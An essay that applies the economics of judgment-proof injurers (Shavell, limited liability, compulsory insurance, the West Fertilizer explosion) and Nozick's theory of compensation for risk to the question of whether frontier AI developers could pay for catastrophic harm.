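# AI developers who could not pay for the harm they cause: compulsory insurance, bonds and near-miss damages in libertarian theory

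## What goes wrong when someone who causes harm cannot pay for it?

A person or company is judgment-proof when it could not pay in full the damages a court might award for the harm it causes. The West Fertilizer Company, a small fertilizer and grain supplier in West, Texas, was judgment-proof in April 2013, when a fire at its plant set off the ammonium nitrate stored there. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), put the losses at nearly $250 million. Business Insurance (2016) reported that the company's liability insurance covered at most $1 million and that the company later filed for bankruptcy. Many neighbours had no home insurance and relied on charities and federal disaster aid.

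Texas law did not require West Fertilizer to carry liability insurance, though it required amusement ride operators to carry $1.5 million of cover and plumbers $300,000. A bill to extend the requirement to businesses like West Fertilizer failed in the state legislature in 2015.

Such cases trouble libertarians, who want people to be free to run their own lives and businesses, and who often let them put strangers at some risk on the understanding that anyone hurt will be compensated. If the freedom to take risks depends on compensating victims, a firm that could never pay has no claim to that freedom. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, raises the same worry about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Trout works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, but the problem is much older than AI and economists have studied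 it closely.

### The legal terms

Courts deal with most accidental harm under tort law, which covers wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract with each other. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, even if they were careful. Negligence makes them pay only if they took less care than the law requires. They usually owe compensatory damages, which are meant to leave the victim no worse off than before the harm. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter.

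All of this assumes that the injurer has the money. Most large businesses are companies with limited liability, so their shareholders can lose what they invested, but victims cannot pursue their personal assets for the rest. One way to supply the money is liability insurance, in which the insurer collects a premium and pays the damages its customer owes, up to a limit. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Another way is a bond, for which the potential injurer sets aside money in advance, or finds a guarantor who promises it, and the money is forfeited if harm occurs or he fails in a duty.

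### Too little care, too much activity

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard account of how people behave when they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. They cannot lose more than they own, so someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Shavell concludes that such people take too little care, engage too readily in dangerous activities and see little point in buying insurance.

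Suppose a firm with $40 million plans a project that could do $100 million of harm to strangers. The chance of an accident is 10 per cent, or 5 per cent if the firm takes a precaution costing $3 million. The precaution is worth taking because it cuts the expected harm (probability times size) from $10 million to $5 million. But the firm can lose only its $40 million in an accident, so under strict liability the precaution cuts its own expected loss from $4 million to $2 million. The firm would spend $3 million to save $2 million, so it skips the precaution.

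Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, a firm whose assets are less than the harm minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. The smaller *y* is, the less the firm gains from each further bit of care, and if *y* is small enough it takes none. In the example, the firm takes the precaution only if 5 per cent of its assets is at least $3 million, so it needs at least $60 million. Adding $200 million of punitive damages would not help, because the firm would still lose only its $40 million and would still skip the precaution.

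Negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose a court would treat skipping the precaution as negligent. A firm that takes the precaution spends $3 million and owes nothing, even if the accident happens. A firm that skips it has a 10 per cent chance of losing its $40 million in assets, an expected loss of $4 million. Taking the precaution is cheaper for any firm with more than $30 million, because 10 per cent of its assets is then more than the $3 million cost. Shavell explains that taking care removes liability under negligence but only makes a judgment less likely under strict liability.

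The result depends heavily on victims being able to prove carelessness in court. If they could prove it in only seven cases out of ten, carelessness would cost the firm an expected $2.8 million, and it would go back to skipping the precaution. A careful firm also owes its victims nothing under negligence, so they bear a 5 per cent chance of an uncompensated $100 million loss. Anyone who allowed the project only because victims would be compensated should find that unsatisfactory, even if the firm's incentives are good.

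The other distortion affects whether the firm runs the project at all. Suppose the project would earn $6 million before any accident costs. A rich firm under strict liability would drop it, because the precaution and the expected damages together come to $8 million. The firm with $40 million expects to pay only $4 million in damages without the precaution, so it goes ahead without it and expects a $2 million profit. But the project imposes $10 million of expected harm, so its expected net loss to society is $4 million.

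A negligence rule does not solve this problem. After paying $3 million for the precaution, the firm would expect a profit of $3 million and leave strangers with $5 million of expected harm, a net loss of $2 million. A rich firm would do the same, because under negligence careful injurers never pay for the harm they still cause. Shavell notes that injurers engage in too much of the activity even when everyone can pay, and that a shortage of assets makes this worse.

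### Why the firm would not insure

Suppose an insurer offers to cover the full $100 million under strict liability, charges a premium equal to its expected payout, and can check whether the firm has taken the precaution. The premium is $5 million with the precaution and $10 million without it. Including the price of the precaution, the firm pays $8 million if it is careful and $10 million if it is not, so it takes care. It also drops the project that earns $6 million. Both distortions disappear, and victims of an accident receive the full $100 million.

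The firm has no reason to buy this policy. Without insurance, it skips the precaution and its expected loss is $4 million, half of what the insured firm pays. Three-fifths of the premium would go towards $60 million of harm that it would never have had to pay for. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) uses a similar calculation to show that a smaller policy is not worth buying either. If the firm bought $10 million of cover and still skipped the precaution, it would pay a premium of $1 million and could lose its remaining $39 million. Its expected cost would rise from $4 million to $4.9 million.

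An owner who dislikes risk might still buy cover. In the 1986 model, if the insurer can observe care, such an owner buys no cover below a certain level of assets and full cover above it. An owner indifferent to risk never buys cover if his assets are less than the harm. Real firms don't always fit the model. West Fertilizer, for example, chose to buy its $1 million policy. The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that every accident is the same size, and Shavell acknowledges that partial cover may be best when sizes vary. A firm can sensibly insure against the smaller accidents it would otherwise have to pay for and leave catastrophes uninsured, because bankruptcy would limit what it paid.

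Competition makes firms even less likely to insure voluntarily. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) objects that firms that insure to meet their obligations are at a disadvantage against firms that do not. In the example, the responsible firm bears $4 million in costs that its rival escapes. This is why Trout holds that a judgment-proof firm will insure against liabilities its lack of assets already protects it from only if the law requires it to.

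An insurance mandate works as intended only if the insurer can observe what the firm does. Otherwise the premium is the same whether or not the firm takes the precaution, so a fully covered firm gains nothing by taking it. The insurer foresees this and charges $10 million. The firm still makes a sound decision about whether to pursue the project, because it now pays for all the harm it can expect to cause, but it skips the precaution. Under strict liability, the firm with $40 million would have skipped it even without insurance. But the uninsured firm would have taken the precaution under negligence, so there the compulsory policy doubles the chance of an accident.

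The firm's expected costs in each situation, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Situation | With the precaution | Without it | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample assets, strict liability | 8 | 10 | Takes it |
| $40 million, strict liability, no insurance | 5 | 4 | Skips it |
| $40 million, negligence, no insurance | 3 | 4 | Takes it |
| Full cover, strict liability, insurer observes care | 8 | 10 | Takes it |
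| Full cover, insurer cannot observe care | 13 | 10 | Skips it |

Shavell's later paper describes two ways insurance can weaken care when the insurer cannot observe how careful a firm is. The familiar one affects firms that could have paid for the harm themselves. An uninsured firm with $150 million would lose $100 million in an accident, but with $80 million of cover it would lose only $20 million, so it has less reason to be careful. The other affects firms that an accident would ruin with or without insurance, because paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. Suppose a firm with $61 million faces strict liability and finds a precaution barely worthwhile because it saves $3.05 million in expected losses. If the firm must buy $30 million of cover, an accident would still take everything it has. But after paying even a careful firm's premium of $1.5 million, it has only $59.5 million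 left to lose, and the precaution is no longer worth its cost.

An insurer partly chooses how much it observes, as West Fertilizer's insurance history suggests. Triangle, the company's insurer until 2010, surveyed the site every year from 2006 to 2009. Its inspectors reported exposed high-voltage wiring and the lack of a structured safety programme, and Triangle declined to renew when the company did not act on enough of their advice. Yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that these surveys did not address the danger of ammonium nitrate catching fire or exploding. The next insurer's lawyer told an investigator that a $1 million policy did not call for much activity on site. That view is reasonable when the insurer can lose at most $1 million, and it suggests that a law requiring only token cover would lead to very little inspection. The Board thought that adequate cover would probably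 have prompted rigorous audits, though one accident is not enough to prove it.

### Limited liability

Owners have considerable influence over how much money victims can reach, so the firm's $40 million need not be a given. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, argue that the ordinary rule of limited liability gives owners a reason to keep that amount small. If a corporation worth $2 billion ran the project directly, it would be liable for the full $100 million of harm and would take the precaution. If it ran the project through a subsidiary with $40 million, it would risk only that $40 million, and under strict liability the precaution would no longer be worthwhile, even though the corporation would be no poorer than before.

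Borrowing has a similar effect. In an American bankruptcy, lenders whose loans are secured by a firm's property collect before the victims of its accidents do. If $25 million of the subsidiary's $40 million comes from such a loan, the owners have only $15 million to lose. Carelessness then costs them an expected $1.5 million even under a negligence rule, so they skip the precaution under that rule too. The owners may also dissolve the company before the harm comes to light. Shareholders commonly remain liable for three to five years after a dissolution, up to the amount they received from it, but some toxic hazards stay hidden much longer.

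There is evidence that firms do these things. Hansmann and Kraakman cite work by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found that the number of small firms grew unusually fast in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. This finding is suggestive, but the count did not show how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger companies.

A cleaner test came from United States v. Bestfoods, a Supreme Court case that narrowed when a parent company must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic sites. The ruling changed the law in some parts of the United States without changing it much in others, so *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) could compare plants in the two groups before and after it. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others over the following five years. Changes to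 production that would have reduced pollution fell by 15 to 17 per cent. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity. The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model would predict.

Akey and Appel list three companies that faced government claims of $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion under the federal programme for cleaning up toxic sites. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered a fraction of what it claimed. Some defenders of limited liability doubt that many victims go unpaid in practice, but the programme's record gives some reason to think they do.

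Libertarians disagree about limited liability for torts. Kinsella (2010), in *Rothbard on Corporations and Limited Liability for Tort*, defends it by arguing that merely owning stock gives no reason to hold someone liable for what a company's employees do. This is a serious argument for protecting a pensioner with a few shares, but a much weaker one for protecting a parent company that runs its subsidiary. Kinsella also quotes with approval Robert Hessen's principle that whoever controls a business should answer personally for the torts of its employees. LoPucki calls limited liability for torts "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes", but his proposal is close to Hessen's principle. He wants a federal statute that would make the beneficial owners who control a company liable for its torts.

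Hansmann and Kraakman concede that even under unlimited liability, shareholders can pay only until they are bankrupt themselves. The original problem therefore remains for any harm larger than the combined wealth of the firm and its shareholders.

### What the model leaves out

Shavell treats the precaution as effort, which does not reduce the money available for damages. If the firm pays for it out of the same $40 million, care becomes slightly cheaper, because some of the money would have gone to victims anyway. In the example, strict liability then works once the firm has $57 million in assets, rather than $60 million. This effect shrinks as accidents become rarer, so it makes little difference for catastrophes.

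The model also holds the size of the harm fixed, which makes the firm's incentives look better than they are. A precaution could leave the probability of an accident at 10 per cent but halve the damage, from $100 million to $50 million. Society's expected loss would fall by $5 million, but a firm with $40 million under strict liability would gain nothing, because either accident would take everything it has.

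Future profits can give such a firm a reason to take more care, because a firm that fails loses them along with its assets. If those profits are worth $30 million today, the firm with $40 million in assets has $70 million at stake, and the $3 million precaution becomes worth taking because it saves the firm $3.5 million. If they are worth $100 million, the firm has $140 million to lose and might pay up to $7 million for a precaution that saves society $5 million. Trout takes this point from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who add that the wish to survive encourages care only when accidents are the main threat to survival. A firm short of cash may fear ordinary commercial failure more, and spending on safety makes that failure more likely. Suppose that spending the $3 million raises the chance of such a failure by two percentage points. With $30 million of future profits at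 stake, that adds $0.6 million to the cost of the precaution, bringing it to $3.6 million, and the firm skips it again. In their model, a firm in this condition may take even less care than Shavell's account predicts.

Reputation can also make a firm careful, chiefly when the people it might hurt are its customers. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the maker has a reason to improve it whatever the courts do. Shavell says in his later paper that cover requirements tend to be undesirable when buyers know the danger. Reputation has less effect when buyers cannot judge the danger, and less still when the victims are strangers to the firm. The pupils of the school 550 feet from West Fertilizer's plant would have been such victims if the plant had exploded during the school day.

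Finally, the model has a single decision-maker who owns whatever the firm could lose, while in a large company managers make the decisions and mostly risk other people's money. Managers who could go to prison may be more careful than the owners, because they have something to lose however little the company has. Shavell counts criminal liability among the possible remedies for that reason. Managers' pay can make them less careful. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution after the Supreme Court's ruling came from firms whose executives' pay increased with the volatility of the company's fortunes. Those executives gained when a gamble succeeded but did not bear the whole loss when it failed.

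## Could AI developers pay for the harm they might cause?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are far richer than West Fertilizer, but they might also do far more harm. Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on its wealth relative to the loss. As losses grow, victims face three limits.

One is the developer's own wealth, which ranges from well under $1 billion for a small start-up to hundreds of billions or more for the largest technology companies.

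Another is the amount that private insurers can cover. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, said in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the largest current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. Trout puts the ceiling at about $20 billion. Weil had assumed $1 trillion in his own paper, though he said in the interview that the true figure was an open question. A trillion looks far too high for now, because by Trout's figures all American property and liability insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, and one such loss would take nearly everything they have to back their other policies.

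Finally, some disasters would make it impossible to collect damages afterwards. Human extinction is the clear case, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid, and Weil adds disasters that stop the courts from working. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion deaths would come to $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. No fund could be that large.

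Weil calls all these harms "practically non-compensable", and a claim for damages fails in each case, but they need different remedies. Insurance can help when a firm lacks assets. A loss too large for insurers needs a richer backer, such as a government, and no backer can help if everyone is dead. Insurers can't always cover more than a firm could pay itself. A small firm can buy cover worth many times its own assets, but the richest AI developers own more than any insurer would agree to cover.

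### Trout's $20 billion test

Trout considers whether AI developers could pay for the largest loss that private insurers could plausibly cover. He does not try to predict how much damage an AI catastrophe would do. The biggest property and liability policies he found, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, pay out in the low billions. Some companies hold several, and he judges that their combined cover never exceeds $20 billion. He estimates this ceiling from existing policies, so it could rise if customers were willing to pay for more cover.

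The insurance industry as a whole has promised far more than it holds. Trout estimates the industry's total cover at $30 trillion to $45 trillion, assuming that its $0.9 trillion of annual premiums equals 2 to 3 per cent of the cover sold. Insurers can promise this much because they don't expect all their customers to claim at once, so an AI failure that hit thousands of businesses on the same day would be dangerous for them.

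Trout thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would leave Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon unable to pay, because each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. That surely still holds. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of its stake in Anthropic by about $50.5 billion in one quarter of 2026. This accounting gain was not cash, but it was more than twice the liability in Trout's test.

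The other verdicts need more revision because Trout's figures date from mid-2025. Anthropic then had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion. Its assets were mostly intangible, such as algorithms, a brand and the knowledge of staff who could leave. Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic or any of the other start-ups, unless investors stayed calm and put in more money.

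Anthropic would now pass the test easily. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November raised more than $100 billion, and the company is now worth $1.4 trillion. Some of the new money may have gone to existing shareholders, who were also selling shares under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Even without the new money, the company could pay $20 billion in cash and keep more than $100 billion.

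But Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing capacity. It can drop some of those commitments. For example, Anthropic and SpaceX can each cancel their $1.25 billion-a-month contract on ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic failed, though, suppliers with broken contracts would compete with accident victims for its remaining assets.

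It is still hard to say whether OpenAI could pay. Trout could not tell in 2025, when the company was valued at $300 billion and had lost about $5 billion the previous year. He doubted that it had $20 billion available, and he did not know whether investors would supply the money or rush to sell. Its valuation has since quadrupled to $1.25 trillion, but its losses have grown even faster. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030.

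Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI could raise the money after an accident. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, suggested in early November that money was still coming in. A month later, Dina described the company as struggling to close a reduced round of $20 billion, the same sum as in Trout's test. To raise $20 billion at the current valuation, existing shareholders would have to give up less than 2 per cent of the company. If an accident wiped out four-fifths of its value, they would still give up less than a tenth. OpenAI could therefore probably pay, unless the accident persuaded investors that the business was finished. Trout's uncertainty is still justified, but the odds that OpenAI could pay look better than they did.

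Trout considered xAI much less exposed than the other start-ups because it controlled a very large computing cluster and had the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune he put at $374 billion. Musk's fortune was a weak reason, because limited liability would have let him abandon the company and keep his money. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and PitchBook (2026) calls it a division. If victims can claim against SpaceX itself, Trout's conclusion is better supported than before, since the contract with Anthropic alone brings in $15 billion a year. If the AI business is in a separate subsidiary, victims may face the obstacle that Hansmann and Kraakman described.

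Trout concluded that a $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt smaller developers and leave victims only partly compensated. Mistral had annualised revenue of about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million, so both would need extraordinary growth before they could pay that much.

### The cover developers carry

Developers' insurance adds very little to these sums. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. One of the newspaper's sources said the figure was significantly lower, but all agreed that the cover was far less than the company might lose in lawsuits. Even $300 million is only 1.5 per cent of the loss in Trout's test, and OpenAI burns through that much cash in under three days at its 2026 rate.

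OpenAI was also considering insuring itself from the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A company that insures itself pays claims with its own money, so its victims have no more to claim than before. A protected fund could still help them by stopping the company from spending the money first. Anthropic has already had to pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself because its insurance did not fully cover it, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

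In the same prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for larger losses from AI incidents, and that insurers may lack the capacity to cover harm on that scale, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Companies tend to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But insurers also have doubts, and EconoFact explains that they lack reliable data on AI incidents from which to predict large losses.

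The wording of existing policies matters as much as their size. Trout expects developers' and businesses' ordinary insurance to cover most of the small losses so far, such as those caused by chatbots that invent facts. But he thinks it all but certain that these policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim to much less than the policy's total limit. A developer whose system shut down a power grid would probably have no cover for the damage. After a catastrophe, victims would have to rely on the developer's own assets.

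### The dispute over inability to pay

Weil treats inability to pay as a central defect of ordinary liability. If an AI system killed a million people, he argues, the award would exceed any plausible insurance policy, bankrupt the developer and leave most of the damage unpaid. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, lists inability to pay first among three reasons why developers spend too little on safety. The other two are the race between developers and the slowness of regulators. Trout once agreed, but he now thinks that competition and overconfidence, among other things, do more than inability to pay to make developers careless.

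Trout supports this with a thought experiment in which OpenAI and xAI must keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He doubts that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, would act much differently. He infers that Shavell's simple model leaves out most of what drives them.

Trout's intuition about Altman and Musk is plausible, but Shavell's model predicts the same thing, so the thought experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The owners of a company worth $300 billion already stand to lose $20 billion in a $20 billion accident, so putting that sum in a reserve does not increase what they could lose. In an accident that costs trillions, they lose the whole company with or without the reserve. The requirement would change incentives only for a firm with less than $20 billion to lose, and investors valued both of the firms Trout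 chose at well above that.

Trout's argument about competition is better. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a developer that fixes the problem gains sales. Preventing rare catastrophes doesn't win sales in this way, and a developer that slows down to do it may fall behind. Managers of a start-up that is losing money may fear being overtaken far more than they fear an unlikely lawsuit. As evidence that developers neglect this work, Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

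This evidence suggests that developers neglect catastrophes, but does not show why. A firm that could not pay for a catastrophe would also neglect it, while still taking care to avoid small accidents it could pay for. A better test would compare rich and poor developers in the same race, much as Akey and Appel compared solvent and less solvent polluters, but Trout does not make this comparison.

However, the behaviour of the richest developers gives him some support. Friedman quotes Musk as saying he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised they were coming whether he took part or not. Lack of money can hardly explain that change of mind. Anthropic could pay a $20 billion judgment several times over, yet it warned investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses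 Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow development unless the whole industry does.

Overconfidence makes the race more dangerous. Venture capital rewards founders who take large gambles, and Trout notes that such founders tend to be unusually optimistic. He compares the race to an auction, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize often wins. Likewise, the developer that most underestimates the danger may be the first to build the most powerful system. Developers would soon correct this mistake if accidents were frequent, but they can't learn from a catastrophe that has never happened.

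### How the two explanations fare as losses grow

The two explanations fit into one calculation. Under strict liability, a firm takes a precaution if it costs less than *q* × min(*y*, *h*), where *q* is how much the firm thinks the precaution lowers the chance of an accident, *y* is what the firm can lose, and *h* is the harm. Inability to pay means that *y* is smaller than *h*, overconfidence makes *q* too small, and competition raises the cost of the precaution because a firm that spends time on safety loses market share.

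Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion, about the value of Anthropic, could take a precaution that lowers the chance of a disaster by one in 10,000, but is overconfident and thinks the reduction is only one in 100,000. The tenfold error is illustrative, since nobody has measured how overconfident developers are.

| Loss | Expected harm avoided | Expected liability avoided | Liability an overconfident firm expects to avoid |
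|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 million | $2 million | $200,000 |
| $16 trillion | $1.6 billion | $140 million | $14 million |
| Extinction | $8 trillion | Nothing | Nothing |

Trout is right that the largest developers can pay for a $20 billion loss, so if they take too little care, the cause lies elsewhere. Weil's concern still applies to small developers. A start-up worth $2 billion would save only $200,000 by taking the precaution, even if it judged the risk perfectly. Its lack of assets weakens its incentive to take care as much as tenfold overconfidence weakens a large developer's.

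The $16 trillion loss is an estimate of what the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States. Friedman uses it as a benchmark because someone might use an AI system to spread an even worse virus. A court would probably award less, because American tort law rarely compensates purely financial losses and, as Weil points out, awards for deaths tend to fall below the values regulators use for a life. But a judgment for even a tenth of the total would be more than Anthropic is worth.

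At this scale, inability to pay and overconfidence both matter, and fixing only one achieves little. An overconfident developer that could lose only its own value would spend up to $14 million on a precaution worth $1.6 billion to society. If it judged the risk correctly but could still lose only its own value, it would spend up to $140 million. If it had to answer for the whole loss but remained overconfident, it would spend up to $160 million. Only a developer that judged the risk correctly and had to answer for the whole loss would spend the full $1.6 billion, and competition might hold it back even then. Trout is right that a $20 billion reserve would make little difference here, but that is because the reserve is only about an eighth of 1 per cent of the loss, which does not show that the other 99.9 per cent is unimportant.

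Victims would also recover much less than the table might suggest. Most of Anthropic's $1.4 trillion is the market's estimate of future profits, which a catastrophe could destroy before anyone collected them. The $131 billion it held in October would pay less than one cent for each dollar of a $16 trillion loss. Some libertarians permit risky activities only if victims are compensated. A developer that could pay one cent on the dollar would not meet that condition, even if Trout is entirely right about what makes executives careful.

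More assets would not help in the case of extinction, because no court would remain to award damages. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Executives would die along with everyone else, which gives them some reason for caution. But Weil told AXRP that their own deaths would be a smaller loss than the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilisation, and that the law should make them take that larger loss into account. Trout observes that industry leaders seem to believe that whoever wins the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, will decide humanity's fate. A leader who believes that and distrusts his rivals may think it safer to race than to stop.

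Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but he expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce that risk too, to the extent that they share causes. Weil's proposal of extra damages for near misses relies on a similar connection. The proposal would fail if an AI system behaved well until nobody could stop it, because there would be no earlier accident for a court to judge.

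## What does Nozick say about people who take risks they cannot pay for?

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts and does little else. In his fourth chapter he asks when people may do things that might hurt strangers. He would let some of them go ahead if they compensate their victims, which raises the question of what to do about people who could not pay. He discusses this question briefly, on pages 71 and 78, but never quite answers it.

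### Boundaries and compensation

Nozick treats rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what a person may do however good the goal. If preventing murder were only a goal, it might be right to kill one innocent person to stop a murderer from killing three, but a side constraint forbids it. His reason is that people lead separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist to avoid worse pain later benefits from his own suffering, while someone whom society makes suffer so that others gain gets nothing in return. In a footnote, Nozick leaves open whether people may violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

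Nozick pictures these rights as a line around each person. A boundary crossing is an act that enters the protected area without that person's consent. Surgery, for example, is a boundary crossing only if the patient has not consented to it. He then asks whether other people must stay outside the line or may cross it if they compensate the person inside.

Compensation is full if it leaves the victim no worse off than he would have been without the act. Nozick assumes that the victim takes reasonable steps to limit his loss. If a factory fire burns a hole in a neighbour's roof and the neighbour leaves it open all winter, the factory owes him for the fire damage but not for the rain damage that followed.

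Full compensation can be less than the victim would have charged for his permission. Suppose a firm gains $5,000 by using a field without asking, and the owner loses $1,000. Paying full compensation leaves the firm with the whole $4,000 surplus, but the owner might have demanded $3,000 if the firm had asked first. Nozick sees no reason why the person who crosses a boundary should keep all the gains, and this is one of his arguments against a general rule that people may cross boundaries without permission if they pay compensation afterwards.

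He also needs to say what it means to forbid an act, since a duty to compensate can discourage people too. His test is that a system forbids an act if it penalises the person who does it, in addition to making him compensate his victims. Compensatory damages on their own forbid nothing, however large they are. A fine on top of them does forbid the act. By this test, a law that fines firms for operating without insurance forbids uninsured operation, even if a particular firm never hurts anyone. (Nozick offers the test as sufficient rather than necessary, because a system can also forbid an act without compensating anybody.)

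### The worry on page 71

Nozick begins by assuming that no one is judgment-proof. In an endnote, he imagines a central computer that records everyone's assets. Each person has enough cash to meet any claim against him, and a court collects by moving money from his account to his victim's. Nozick says interesting problems will arise when he drops the assumption about cash.

Even in this convenient world, Nozick would not permit every boundary crossing that the injurer pays for. One reason is that people would fear some acts, such as assault, even if they were certain of compensation. On page 71 he adds that a system permitting all such crossings would use people as means and upset their plans, and that money cannot make up for some injuries. Where money could make up for an injury, he asks how the agent can know that he will be able to pay. He wonders in brackets whether one could insure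 against this, but does not pursue the question.

Nozick's risk-taker is more honest than the firm in Shavell's model. He fully intends to pay for the harm he causes but cannot tell how much he will owe. If the harm exceeds his assets, he cannot fully compensate the victim, whatever he intended, so the problem applies to conscientious AI developers as much as to reckless ones. Insurance solves this problem only up to the limit of the policy.

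Nozick thinks it would go too far to prohibit every crossing without prior consent, though doing so would avoid the worry. A driver cannot ask permission from a pedestrian he will hit by accident next year, because he does not know who that will be. In other cases the victim is known, but reaching him would cost more than the act is worth. If the law also punished accidental crossings, even careful people could never be sure of avoiding punishment. Nozick therefore allows some crossings with compensation paid afterwards, mainly where prior agreement is impossible or very expensive. He admits that he has no precise rule for how expensive it must be.

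### Three ways to treat a risky act

Acts that only might cross a boundary pose a harder problem. On the view Nozick is defending, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying $10,000 of someone's property has an expected cost of one penny. If imposing that risk also violates the owner's rights, then so does almost everything people do near one another. Otherwise, there must be some level of risk below which imposing it violates no rights, and Nozick cannot find a principled way to set that level.

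He leaves the line undrawn and sets out three possible rules for a risky act:

- Prohibit it, and punish whoever does it even if he pays compensation or nobody is hurt.
- Permit it if the actor compensates the people whose boundaries he actually crosses.
- Permit it if the actor compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not they come to harm.

Suppose a factory exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100,000 injury. If it has to pay only the people it injures, it can expect to pay $100,000 to one neighbour. If it has to pay everyone at risk, it might give each of them $100, the expected value of the harm. The neighbours could then turn payment for risk into compensation for victims by pooling the $100,000 and giving it to whoever is injured. Nozick regards paying everyone at risk as the fairest arrangement, but he thinks measuring each person's risk and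 sending out the money would be enormously cumbersome.

Pooling works less well than Nozick suggests. Even if the injuries are independent, there is about a one-in-four chance that two or more neighbours will be hurt and the fund will run short. Pooling fails completely if one explosion would injure all 1,000 neighbours. Each still faces a one-in-1,000 risk and receives $100, but the fund holds $100,000 against a loss of $100 million. The neighbours would have to share the risk with people elsewhere who face different dangers, which is what an insurer arranges. The explosion at West injured many people at once, and an AI catastrophe would too.

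When the injurer is short of money, paying everyone at risk has the advantage that the payment is due before any harm occurs. A firm with $40 million could not pay for a $100 million accident, but if the chance of one was 5 per cent, it could pay the expected harm of $5 million in advance. It would then face the same costs as a fully insured firm and have the same reason to be careful, provided someone could check how careful it was. After an accident, though, its neighbours would have only $5 million between them to set against $100 million of harm.

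### Death and the sale of claims

Death is the hardest case for any rule that relies on compensation, because no payment can leave a dead person as well off as before. Nozick considers paying the victim's relatives or favourite charities, or maintaining an elaborate grave, but finds obvious flaws in all of these as compensation for the victim. He suggests that the next best thing might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk while they are alive to enjoy the money.

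He also describes a way for people to get that money under a rule that requires payment only for actual deaths. Suppose the law requires $10 million to go to the estate of anyone the activity kills. Someone with a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed can sell the right to that payment now, to a company that buys many such rights. The right is worth at most $1,000, and the company would pay somewhat less to allow for interest and profit. The seller keeps the sale price, and the company collects the $10 million only if the activity kills him.

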